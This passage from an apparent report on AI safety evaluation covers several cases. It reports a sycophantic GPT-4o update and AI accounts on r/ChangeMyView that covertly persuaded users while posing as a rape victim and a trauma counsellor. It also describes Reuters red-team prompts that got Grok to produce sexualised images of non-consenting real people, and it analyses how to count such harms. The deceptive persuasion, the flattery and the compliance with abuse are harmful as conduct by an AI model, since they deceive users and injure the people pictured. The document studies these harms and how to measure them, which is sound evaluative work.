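Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI suspects that together they made the model sycophantic. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and plans to let volunteers try some models before launch. Volunteers at least know they are testing something, but like any early users, they may not represent everyone else.

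### The Reddit experiment

Outsiders can't decide which model a platform's users get, but they can join the platform themselves. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

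The Zurich team's anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), argued that earlier studies of AI persuasion had limited "ecological validity", in the newer sense of the term. Many had used paid participants who knew they were being observed. The team wanted to know how well AI persuaded people who were simply using the forum.

The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI comment. For the generic kind, the models received only the post. For the personalised kind, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. For the third kind, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The AI drafted 16 replies, a second model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes.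 A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

| Type of comment | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Trained on winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary human comments | 3% | 2–3% |

The random assignment supports comparisons among the three kinds of AI comment. The first two rows are almost the same, so there is no clear sign that the personal details helped. The comparison with humans is weaker because the researchers had no randomly assigned human comments and let the AI answer only posts that required no knowledge of recent events.

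Missing data is a larger worry. The AI commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped those that were later deleted, which left 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI won roughly 70 deltas on the remaining posts. Counting every dropped post as a failure would reduce its success rate from about 15% to 6.6%. Even under this harsh assumption, its rate is more than twice the human rate, so the AI may well have been more persuasive, but the claimed three- to sixfold advantage is much less certain. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas, or about 8% per comment. These totals presumably include follow-up replies and posts that the draft left out.

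Neither the forum's moderators nor its members knew about the study while it was running. The moderators told members in April 2025 and reported that some accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reproduces a statement in which the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They said revealing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule.

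The university's ethics committee had considered the plan "exceptionally challenging", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The moderators, quoted in Search Engine Journal, also accused the team of switching from the approved "values based arguments" to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent.

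Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish. The university committee now intends to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities beforehand.

The deception may have harmed the forum as well as its members. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots. Members might be warier in a later study, partly because of this one. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum's discussions, which avoided deceiving members but couldn't show whether the original posters would have changed their minds.

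Some research without prior consent may still be defensible. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst describes what she would look for:

- the risk is no greater than in daily life
- no other method could answer the question
- the knowledge seems worth it
- the researchers tell participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data
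- whoever is responsible for the community, here the moderators, has agreed.

Hurst thinks the false trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category. She admits she might not have foreseen this as a member of the committee. Reviewing only the plan can miss such risks, because an AI that writes its own comments can introduce risks that nobody included in the plan.

### Changing people's feeds with their consent

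Other researchers have run experiments on X with people who agreed to take part. Participants install a browser extension that rearranges the posts they see, so the researchers don't need the platform's help.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. A language model identified these posts while each participant's feed was loading. One experiment moved them further down the feed, and the other added more of them. In each experiment, a randomly chosen control group kept an unchanged feed. The treatment began after three days without changes and lasted seven days. In total, 1,256 people completed the study.

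Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw less of the hostile content became 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more of it became 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.2 to 4.1 and 0.2 to 4.8 degrees. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so the researchers could get consent without revealing exactly what they were changing.

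Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and much longer project, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, which tested five ways of reordering or adding posts on X, Facebook and Reddit over six months around the 2024 American election. The sample had 9,386 people, 2,729 of them in a control group. On average, the five treatments narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. The project's overall index of hostility between parties changed by 0.03 standard deviations, which is very small. Participants spent 0.32 more minutes a day on X and slightly less time on the other two sites, and reported somewhat worse experiences.

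Consent makes the sample less representative. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension in Stray and colleagues' study, only 55% kept it for a week and answered a survey, both required for inclusion in the final sample. Both studies covered only people using X in a desktop browser, and Piccardi and colleagues also required feeds with at least 5% political content. An extension changes only its user's feed. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because people who write posts would then adapt too.

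A researcher could use the same technique to hide Grok's replies from some consenting users and measure how this affects their beliefs or their own requests to Grok. The technique couldn't be used to measure the harm to a woman in a faked picture, because everyone without the extension would still see the picture. The participants' consent also wouldn't cover the woman.

An experiment can cause some of the harm it studies even when participants consent. Piccardi and colleagues made one group slightly more hostile to the other party, and angrier and sadder while using X. The effects on mood had faded by the survey after the experiment. Participants could also quit by uninstalling the extension, while the people targeted by the Zurich researchers could not opt out.

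### Outside tests of Grok

Once a product is public, journalists and campaigners can test it without the company's permission. In January 2026, nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another to Grok. They asked for sexualised or humiliating versions and pretended that the people pictured had not consented. Reuters published the results on 3 February as *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* has a fuller version.

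| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 successes, the reporters had also told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had told it that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sexual acts.

The lack of consent was fictional, but Grok could not detect this, so the reporters could test its response to abuse without abusing an unwilling stranger. They also gave identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined every time. This comparison is damning even if the prompts weren't a random sample, because it shows that companies could build systems that refused these requests.

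The fall from 82% to 67% may not reflect an improvement in Grok. Even if every request were independent, the margin of error on the 14-point difference would be 17 points, so chance alone could explain it. The true margin is probably wider, because each reporter made several requests, and at least one continued with more extreme requests in the same conversation, so the results are likely to be correlated. Reuters also did not report that the second set of requests repeated the first, and a few harder requests could have lowered the rate without any change to Grok.

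The dates also complicate the comparison. X announced on 14 January that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported. The first batch began that day, so it may include results from before and after a change. The second batch came five days after Reuters first asked the companies for comment, which gave them time to adjust the system. They didn't answer questions about whether they had.

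A request can also fail without being refused. Although 24 requests failed to produce a sexualised image, Grok declined a request as inappropriate in only seven cases, apparently across both batches. In others it didn't respond, gave a generic error or produced pictures of someone else. Some of those requests might have succeeded on a second attempt.

Even with thousands of prompts, a test like this would measure how often the chatbot complies with requests that reporters chose. Prevalence also depends on how often people make such requests. If abusive requests had fallen from one in ten to one in 1,000 between the two batches, prevalence would have fallen from 8.2% to 0.07% at Reuters' success rates. If they had instead doubled to one in five, prevalence would have risen to 13.5%. The reporters would have recorded the same results in both cases. Reuters found that the public account was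 no longer producing images on the same scale, while the chatbot still produced them when asked.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), the review for parents mentioned earlier, has a broader design. Its reviewers tried free and paid accounts, and in the app they gave both true and false ages. Teenagers who gave their real age in the app could use only default chat, children's voice features, one companion character and, for subscribers, image generation. The website didn't ask for an age. On X, an account whose stated age was 14 received specific guidance on violence and illegal drugs.

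Someone who tested only the app and gave honest ages would have missed the easiest way for a teenager to reach adult features. The reviewers also found problems under those conditions, including sexualised images with the children's mode switched on. After January's restrictions on editing, they still found it relatively easy to get revealing pictures of real people with a free account.

Common Sense Media ran these tests from November 2025 to January 2026, while X and xAI were changing both the image features and the restrictions. The review doesn't give separate dates for each surface, so some of the differences may be due to when each was tested. The reviewers avoided sophisticated tricks that most teenagers couldn't use, which suits a guide for parents. But the review doesn't give a count of attempts and failures, so nobody can repeat it later and tell whether Grok has improved.

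### Testing without causing the harm

The most representative way to test an image-editing feature on X is to release it to every user, which is roughly what happened in December 2025. Evaluators can avoid much of the harm that followed that release by using different methods to test different parts of the problem.

A tester can measure how often Grok complies with abusive requests by using photographs of consenting adults, as Reuters did. She can measure how often people make such requests by counting them in existing traffic. Neither task requires her to publish a new abusive picture. Public use is needed only to learn what people will ask of a new feature and how far they will copy one another. In those tests, the developer can limit the damage by obtaining consent, setting stopping rules and making publication reversible.

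A trial on X needs consent from the people in the photographs as well as the users requesting the edits, because the people photographed face most of the risk. xAI could let trial users edit only pictures posted by others who had joined the trial. This would make the test safer but less realistic, since people may behave better towards volunteers and those who want to humiliate someone may not join. A low abuse rate in such a trial would therefore be weak evidence of how the general public would behave.

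A **stopping rule** states in advance how much harm will end a trial. Suppose a developer tolerates one harmful picture per 10,000 requests and plans a trial of 10,000 requests that will stop at the third harmful picture. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the trial has an 8% chance of stopping early. If the true rate is ten times higher, the trial will almost certainly stop early, after about 3,000 requests on average, and produce three harmful pictures instead of the ten or so expected from a full trial.

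That works only if someone notices the pictures quickly. At the pace that The New York Times measured around the new year, an hour's delay would let through about 20,000 more images of all kinds. Stopping rules also need to be based on a measure of the right harm. OpenAI monitored its A/B test of GPT-4o, but a rule based on thumbs-down ratings might never have stopped the test. And stopping rules are inadequate for harms so serious that one case is too many, because they take effect only after harm has occurred.

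**Reversible publication** means releasing an output so that the company can withdraw it later. xAI could show a new picture only to the person who requested it while a second system or a human checked it, and publish it an hour later if it passed. A trial could also keep pictures out of search and recommendations. But hiding pictures reduces the imitation that the developer may want to study, and deleting them doesn't remove copies that people have already saved. Similarly, OpenAI could replace its sycophantic model within a day or so, but it couldn't undo what people had done over the weekend with the model's encouragement.

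## Measuring harm when every output is published

Replays, simulations and live tests mostly measure a rate, such as the share of requests a bot answers with a harmful picture. The rate can be the same whether the bot makes ten such pictures a day or a million. It also leaves out the people who see the pictures and the person shown in them, who may never have used the product.

### From a request to an injury

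On New Year's Eve 2025, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph of herself in a red dress on X. The next day she saw notifications that other users were asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini. She assumed it would refuse, but pictures of her nearly naked were soon circulating, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026). When she protested on X, more users asked Grok for even more explicit pictures.

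Her injury came at the end of a chain that starts with requests:

```
harmful pictures published  =  abusive requests × compliance rate
total harm                  =  sum over those pictures of the injury to the person shown
```

A refusal test measures only the compliance rate. Reuters counted 102 attempts in a ten-minute period on 2 January to get Grok to put people in bikinis. Grok complied fully with at least 21 of them and partly with seven more, or 27% in all.

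The harm a picture does depends on who sees it, how long it stays online and whether people copy it. The links in the chain also affect one another. Yukari protested because she had been hurt, and her protest led to new requests.

### Four counts of Grok's images

Four groups have counted sexualised pictures in large samples from Grok's account on X. One is the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). The Decoder reproduces CCDH's results, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives its definition of "sexualised".

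| Source | Period | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | About 20,000 pictures | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 pictures drawn at random from 4.6 million | Realistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids | 65% |
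| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 of 4.4 million pictures | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 41% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations in which Grok made a picture | Explicit requests for an intimate picture of a real person that Grok fulfilled | 2.94% to 3.05% |

Most of the difference between the first three shares disappears if one counts only women. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample, which reduces the 53% share to 43%. According to Newswav, almost two million of CCDH's three million sexualised pictures were of women, which is also about 43% of all the pictures, sexualised or not. The agreement is partly luck, since the definitions still differ and Bouchaud's period began before the rush of requests. Still, the differences between the three counts are no reason to think that any of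 them was badly wrong.

None of these percentages shows how much the number of images grew. The New York Times found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, a 14-fold increase. If the sexualised share had been the same in both periods, an evaluator who tracked only the share would have reported no change.

CCDH did not look at the requests or the original photographs, so its figures can't show how many pictures were of real people, how many originals were already revealing, or who had consented. A picture that Grok made of Elon Musk in a bikini, which he shared on 31 December, would fit the definition. Yet OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, describes all three million pictures as non-consensual.

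Fontana and colleagues used a definition that is narrower in one way, because it requires the user to have asked for a sexualised picture. It excludes a holiday photograph if the user only wanted a better sunset. But it includes a picture made by asking to open the top two buttons of a shirt, which CCDH's definition might not cover.

Fontana and colleagues could not verify consent either. In 57 of their 1,526 cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, and leaving out those cases gives the lower figure of 2.94%. Some people in the remaining cases may have agreed to the edit, and some of the 57 users may have lied about being the person pictured.

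### Whether the problem shrank

The reported share of abusive pictures fell from 65% in early January to 3% by March, but part of that drop comes from the change of definition, and nobody knows how much. Fontana and colleagues began collecting data after X's January restrictions, so they say they can't tell whether the abuse had increased or decreased.

The two samples from AI Forensics showed that the share of sexualised pictures on X fell in January. The evidence suggests that the abuse then continued at a lower level. In the later study, abusive conversations appeared throughout the five weeks. They made up a low single-digit percentage of image conversations on most days, more than 4% on several and slightly more than 6% on one.

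Measuring the whole change would require applying one definition to both periods. A group that had saved pictures from the turn of the year could reclassify them by Fontana and colleagues' rules, but it would also need the requests, many of which are no longer available.

Counts of requests are hard to compare with counts of pictures. *Grok'd*, by the research organisation Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), found 1,641 requests for Grok to make images in one hour on 7 January. The estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) works out at about 11,400 sexualised pictures an hour. CIR searched by keyword, so it missed requests worded differently, and CCDH included pictures that nobody had asked Grok to sexualise. For both reasons, the request count is a poor guide to the total number of sexualised pictures.

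The keyword search also affects CIR's percentages. CIR reports that 98% of the requests about women were sexualised. A search for words typical of abuse will mostly find abuse, so this figure can't show how common abuse was among all requests. CIR acknowledges this selection bias.

### Three denominators for the same cases

Even with one definition and one period, the rate depends on what the evaluator divides by. The 1,526 cases in the study by Fontana and colleagues give two very different rates, and the users behind them give a third:

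```
1,526 cases / 50,041 image conversations the researchers could analyse   =  3.05%
1,526 cases / 2,039,067 conversations of all kinds                       =  0.075%
839 users with at least one case / 19,998 users who asked for an image   =  4.2%
```

The first rate (3.05%) is about 40 times the second (0.075%) because only about one conversation in 40 contained a picture that the researchers could analyse. A company that wanted to look safe could accurately quote the second rate, and a critic could accurately quote the first. Assessing the image tool requires the first rate, while estimating how often a typical request to Grok ends in this kind of abuse requires the second.

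Both rates can fall without anyone being better off. If X added a popular button for restoring old photographs and the number of image conversations doubled, the first rate would halve, but the same people would still appear in sexualised pictures. The second rate would also fall if a World Cup prompted many more questions about football.

A count per day avoids this problem. If the Grok account still posted about 630,000 replies a day, as it did in August 2025, a rate of 0.075% would mean about 470 abusive pictures a day. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because X's later restrictions may have changed the volume a great deal, but an evaluator inside the company could look it up.

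The researchers kept only conversations in which Grok made a picture and left out every request it refused, so none of the three rates measures how often Grok complied with requests. The 3.05% therefore can't be compared with the 27% in Reuters' ten-minute count, or used to show that Grok's safeguards had become nine times as good.

### Sampling error and classification error

CCDH found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children among its 20,000 pictures. The total was about 4.62 million, so each picture in the sample stands for about 231. A count of 101 rare events is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about 82 to 123, which gives a 95% range for the total:

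```
estimate    101 × 231  ≈  23,000
low end      82 × 231  ≈  19,000
high end    123 × 231  ≈  28,000
```

The figure for all sexualised pictures is much more precise. With 12,995 cases, its sampling error is about 0.7 percentage points either way, or roughly 30,000 pictures out of three million.

People often drop these ranges when they repeat an estimate. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But 23,000 is the middle of the range, and the true number could be several thousand lower. The category also differs from CCDH's, which was sexualised images and included pictures of children in swimwear. CCDH's sample can't show how many of these images would legally count as abuse material in a given country.

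The range also assumes that the classifier made no mistakes. Even an excellent classifier can cause serious errors when the category is rare. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other 19,899 pictures, 20 of the 101 would be false alarms. Checking the flagged pictures by hand would remove these but wouldn't find any children the classifier missed.

Bouchaud did a similar count by hand. Among about 20,000 pictures, he found 30 (0.15%) of girls or young women in minimal attire who appeared to be 18 or younger. CCDH's figure was 0.5%, and chance can't explain a gap that large. The two samples covered different dates, and Bouchaud's 30 did not include boys. He also warned against generalising from his data. The choice of period and definition can evidently matter more than sampling error, which is the only error that the range of 19,000 to 28,000 accounts for.

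The study of February and March shows how much a classifier's mistakes can matter. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them. Without the reviewer, Fontana and colleagues would have reported a prevalence of 5.3%. They used one reviewer for most of the work to spare others from seeing the pictures. When three of them labelled a trial set of 200 conversations, they mostly agreed but sometimes differed over whether a picture was intimate or whether the person in it was real.

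The evidence for the claim that the model missed few cases is weaker than it looks. The trial set contained only 100 of the roughly 47,400 conversations that the model had cleared. If one of those 100 had really been a case, it would represent about 470 others and raise the estimated prevalence from 3% to 4%.

Another 1,436 conversations had pictures that the researchers could no longer retrieve. The prevalence of abuse among all 51,477 image conversations was therefore between 2.96%, if none of these was abusive, and 5.75%, if all of them were. The true figure is probably nearer the low end, although survivorship bias means the missing conversations are more likely than the rest to be abusive.

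### A minority of users made most of the requests

Of the 839 users with a confirmed case, 170 had more than one and together accounted for 56.2% of the cases. The nine most active users averaged 34 cases each. The researchers found about 41 cases on an average day, so one busy user could cause much of a daily peak. Ordinary use of Grok seems to be less concentrated. Bobek and colleagues found that the top 1% of users accounted for 8.56% of activity in spring 2025, whereas the nine most active users in the abuse data, also about 1% of their group, made 20.3% of the abusive requests.

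If X had suspended every user after their first confirmed case, the 839 users would still have produced one picture each, but the other 687 pictures would never have existed. That is a reduction of 45% if nobody opened a new account, though some people probably would have. Six of the 20 most prolific accounts in CIR's snapshot had joined X within about a year.

A sample makes abuse look less concentrated than it is. Someone who made two abusive requests appears as a repeat requester only if the sample includes both. If the sample includes one conversation in ten, it will include both requests for 1% of these people and only one for 18%. About 95% of those who appear in the sample will therefore seem to have made only one abusive request. Many of the 669 apparent one-time users may have made more than one.

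Requests were much less concentrated among targets than among requesters. The two people identified most often, both entertainers, each appeared in 28 conversations. About 81% of the people shown appeared to be women, and the researchers' AI model classed 22.7% as private individuals. The 22.7% figure is unreliable because the model assigned the right public role only 52% of the time in a check. Human reviewers also had trouble, since it is often impossible to tell from a picture and a short profile whether someone earns a living from her posts.

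### Audience size

An *impression* is one display of a post on somebody's screen. Bobek and colleagues report that the median reply from Grok in spring 2025 had 44 impressions and no likes, replies or reposts. Most of those replies answered questions. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for sexualised pictures, which may well attract more attention.

The median number of impressions describes a typical post but doesn't measure how far the few most viewed posts spread. Suppose Grok publishes 1,000 harmful pictures, of which 990 get 44 impressions each and ten get 100,000 each. The median is 44, but the ten pictures account for 96% of all impressions. An evaluator who checked 50 of the 1,000 pictures at random would have a 60% chance of seeing none of the ten.

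If the platform shares its data, the evaluator can sample impressions instead of posts. A picture with 100,000 impressions is then far more likely to be sampled than one with 44, and the result is the harmful share of what people see on X. This figure is useful for judging the effect of X's recommendations, but used alone it would give almost no weight to the people in the other 990 pictures.

A picture may severely injure its target even when few people see it, because those few are often the people whose opinion matters most to her. Grok posts the picture in the thread, and in Bouchaud's data 97.5% of the replies that called on Grok were under someone else's post. The target may get a notification, as Yukari did, and the other readers may include friends and colleagues who follow her.

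People who used older tools often chose a small audience. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, an interview study with perpetrators and victims, found that perpetrators most commonly sent the pictures by direct message to the victim, to her friends or family, or to their own friends. A message to one employer or parent would add very little to a count of impressions.

Some of the harm doesn't depend on how many people see the picture. *There is nothing fake about the harm* lists anxiety, depression, suicidal thoughts, disrupted work and relationships, fear of being stalked, and the loss of control over a picture that might reappear at any time. A woman can fear that the picture will reappear even after a post with 20 views, because she can't know whether a viewer saved it. Yukari told Reuters that she felt shame for a body that wasn't hers.

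Multiplying impressions by a fixed injury per view would therefore give a wrong estimate of total harm. So would multiplying CCDH's three million by the injury Yukari suffered, because the three million include willing participants and people who don't exist. Fontana and colleagues did not study victims' experiences or how far the pictures spread. To learn about the injury, researchers would have to ask a sample of the people pictured, many of whom would have good reasons not to answer.

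### Time online

Most posts reach nearly all of their audience within a day. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan measured impressions repeatedly on what was then Twitter for *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (2023). The median post got half of its impressions within about 80 minutes, and after 24 hours about 95% of posts were getting hardly any new ones. A moderator who removes a typical picture the next day therefore prevents very few views.

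X was often slower than that. *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (Gilmour, 2026) reports that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children that CCDH found were still public on 15 January, at least a week after Grok made them. According to Engadget, CCDH also found that people could still open images by their direct web address after the posts containing them were gone. An evaluator who counts a deleted post as a deleted image would overstate how well the removal worked.

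The requests disappeared much faster, and most of those in Reuters' count were gone within 90 minutes. If Grok's pictures followed the usual pattern, they had reached about half their audience by then. A researcher who looked that evening would have found few of the requests that led to them.

Late removal still prevents people from finding a picture by searching for the person's name, and it may reduce the fear that the picture will resurface. An evaluator should therefore record both how long each picture stayed up and whether the file itself is gone. The share of pictures that X eventually removed would not show whether they stayed up for ten minutes or ten days.

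### Making and publishing in one step

People who used older undressing tools had to post the pictures themselves, whereas Grok posts them directly on X. Many people may have stopped before posting, out of boredom, shame or fear of being caught, and a website could check a picture when somebody uploaded it. Grok also posts from its own account, so the person who asked for the picture has posted only a few words, which are easy to delete.

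An invented example shows how much this step can matter. Suppose 10,000 people briefly want to see a stranger undressed. If they need a separate tool, 5% find and use one, and a fifth of those post the result, so 100 pictures become public. If the same 10,000 people all ask Grok in a reply instead, and it complies with 30% of the requests, 3,000 pictures become public.

One objection is that people could make such pictures without Grok. CIR acknowledges that many technologies can produce them, and Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, argues that the problem of AI-made sexual images on X goes far beyond Grok. If some users would have made and posted the same pictures with another tool, the harm that Grok added is smaller than the total. In the example, the added harm would be 2,900 pictures, not 3,000.

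The interviews in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* give the objection some support. All ten perpetrators had made and shared pictures, so the extra step had not stopped them. But people who made a picture and never shared it are harder to find and less likely to volunteer. The extra step probably matters most to casual users. Most of the 839 users Fontana and colleagues identified appeared only once, which fits this, although the sample makes casual use look more common than it was.

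The scale of the rush also suggests that Grok did more than replace other tools. The New York Times compares the 1.8 million pictures with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The ratio is about 40 to one, but the pictures were mostly stills, many of people in swimwear, and the videos took much more work to make. Nobody knows how many pictures people made with private tools and kept to themselves. The count for X may be larger partly because it is the only one that outsiders could make.

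The same difficulty affects comparisons with other companies' products. CIR observes that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana had been "far less visibly abused at scale", and credits their safeguards. Better safeguards probably explain part of the difference, since ChatGPT and Google's Gemini refused the requests that Reuters' reporters tried on them. But those products show a picture only to the person who asked for it, so CIR would miss much of any abuse there. An evaluator would need the companies' private logs to compare fairly how often each tool makes abusive pictures. She could compare how often such pictures are published on X, if X let her collect enough posts and she could tell which tool had made each picture.

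## Judging a finished evaluation, and what the law asks

Most people who rely on a safety evaluation did not run it. A regulator, a journalist or a company that wants to add a model to its website has to work out which conclusions in the finished report to believe.

### Starting from the claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a method based on psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. It separates three steps that are easily confused. A *measurement* gives a property a value, such as 15 correct answers to 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. An *evaluation* interprets the measurement, for instance as skill in competition mathematics. A *claim* may go further, such as that the system reasons like a human expert. *Validity* is how well the evidence supports the interpretation, so the same test can be valid for one claim and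 invalid for another.

The first thing to establish about a finished evaluation is whether its claim concerns a criterion or a construct. A *criterion* is something testers can observe directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook. A *construct* is an abstract idea, such as reasoning or trustworthiness, that they can measure only through stand-ins. A model's results on math Olympiad problems are reasonable evidence of how well it would answer the questions in a linear algebra textbook, because the two kinds of problem overlap. They are much weaker evidence of human-level reasoning, which also takes common sense and adaptability. A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what the testers measured.

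Salaudeen and colleagues group that evidence under five forms of validity. The right-hand column applies each to a bot that edits photographs in public.

| Form of validity | General question | Question about the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Does it include requests made under strangers' photographs? |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with a trusted standard, or predict later outcomes? | Did earlier versions with better scores make fewer abusive pictures after release? |
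| Construct | Does the test measure the intended idea and nothing else? | Does the bot refuse because consent is missing, or because it spotted a banned word? |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Does a score from the programming interface hold for the public account? |
| Consequential | What follows when people use the result this way? | Will engineers train the bot to pass the test without making it safer? |

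Brunswik's rule about sampling situations mainly concerns content and external validity. Salaudeen and colleagues stress more than he did that a test that fails to measure what its designers intended may still support a narrower claim, though critics often conclude that it shows nothing. Someone who can't rerun the test can use this point to decide how much to conclude from it.

A flawed evaluation can have legal as well as scientific consequences. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and that developers of the riskier models have many more obligations. If the benchmarks don't track the risk, the extra obligations may fall on the wrong developers.

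### Studying what people do with the outputs

Even a valid measurement of a model's outputs leaves out what people do with them. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls the outputs *first-order effects* and the longer-term results of using them *second-order effects*. Most benchmarks for generative AI consist of single questions with single answers, so they can't show whether people believe an answer, act on it or change their habits because of it. *Reality Check* is a position paper that relies more on argument than on new data. It recommends combining *red teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its failures, with *field testing*, which shows how common those failures are in regular use.

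The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses a similar combination in its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), announced in 2024. An application goes through model testing, red teaming and field testing with ordinary users. In one pilot task, chatbots had to discuss television series without giving away the plot. Because all three methods examine the same application, evaluators can see whether a chatbot that withholds spoilers under scripted questioning also withholds them in casual conversation. Spoilers are a safe substitute for harmful information, but a chatbot that withholds them may still reveal more dangerous material.

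In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) object that figures such as an "11% hallucination rate" (the share of answers with invented facts) rarely come with an explanation of 11% of what, for whom or under which conditions. They compare most current testing to a clinical trial and want to add something like epidemiology, which follows a treatment's effects in the population. They cite a workplace study of generative AI in which observation showed that employees took on more tasks and their work became more fragmented. Managers who knew only the model's test scores might have expected it to save time.

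The FRAME project runs trials in which large panels of people use commercial AI systems for set tasks, then describe how they used the systems or why they gave up. This should reveal much that a benchmark misses. But the organisers choose the tasks, so the mix of requests is not a sample of real use. The panels also consist of consenting users, which leaves out the people whose photographs strangers edit with these systems.

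### Whether safety is a property of the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that, with a few exceptions, safety is not a property of a model. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful file or link. The email's text may be polite, and the harm lies in the file or link, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. A better-trained model can't solve this problem, so they would put more of the defences elsewhere, such as in email filters.

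This argument fits image editing well, because whether an edit is abusive often depends on who posted the photograph and who asked for the change. The platform has this information, but the model has it only if the software includes it in the input.

The best reply concerns dangerous abilities. If skilled testers remove a model's safeguards, train it further and still can't get it to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, it probably won't explain this in an app or on X either. In the notation used earlier, if *h(x)* is close to zero in every situation that anyone could create, the mix of situations in real use doesn't matter.

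This reply supports a claim that a model cannot do something, provided the testers tried hard enough and nobody later gives the model a tool that supplies the missing knowledge. It doesn't establish how often a capable model will do something. Any good image editor can undress someone in a photograph, so a developer can't use the reply to defend an isolated test of that risk.

### Seven questions for a launch report

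Salaudeen and colleagues warn that no checklist can settle every question of validity. A short checklist can still show a reader where a claim goes beyond its evidence.

1. **Claim:** What does the developer predict, and how often will it happen?
2. **Object:** Did the testers use the model, the bot or the platform, and which version?
3. **Population:** Whose use does the result describe, and in what period?
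4. **Frame:** Where did the test situations come from, and which situations could never have been selected?
5. **Realism:** Which parts of the setting did the testers copy, and could the model tell that it was a test?
6. **Outcome:** What counted as harm, who judged it, and what is the denominator?
7. **Later check:** Did the developer publish a forecast that real use could prove wrong?

In an invented case, a social network plans to let everyone use a bot that edits any photograph when someone tags the bot in a reply. In its launch report, the company claims that the bot is safe, that fewer than 1% of requests will produce a nude or nearly nude picture of a real person, and that the new version is safer than the old one, which a small group has been trying. The company ran 6,000 tests, all with the bot's real instructions and filters.

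| Kind of request | Where the requests came from | Tests | Nude pictures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright requests for nudity | Staff wrote them | 4,000 | 2 | 0.05% |
| Ordinary edits | A random sample from the company's private photo app | 1,500 | 0 | 0% |
| Changes to a stranger's clothing | Staff wrote ten for each of 50 real threads | 500 | 40 | 8% |

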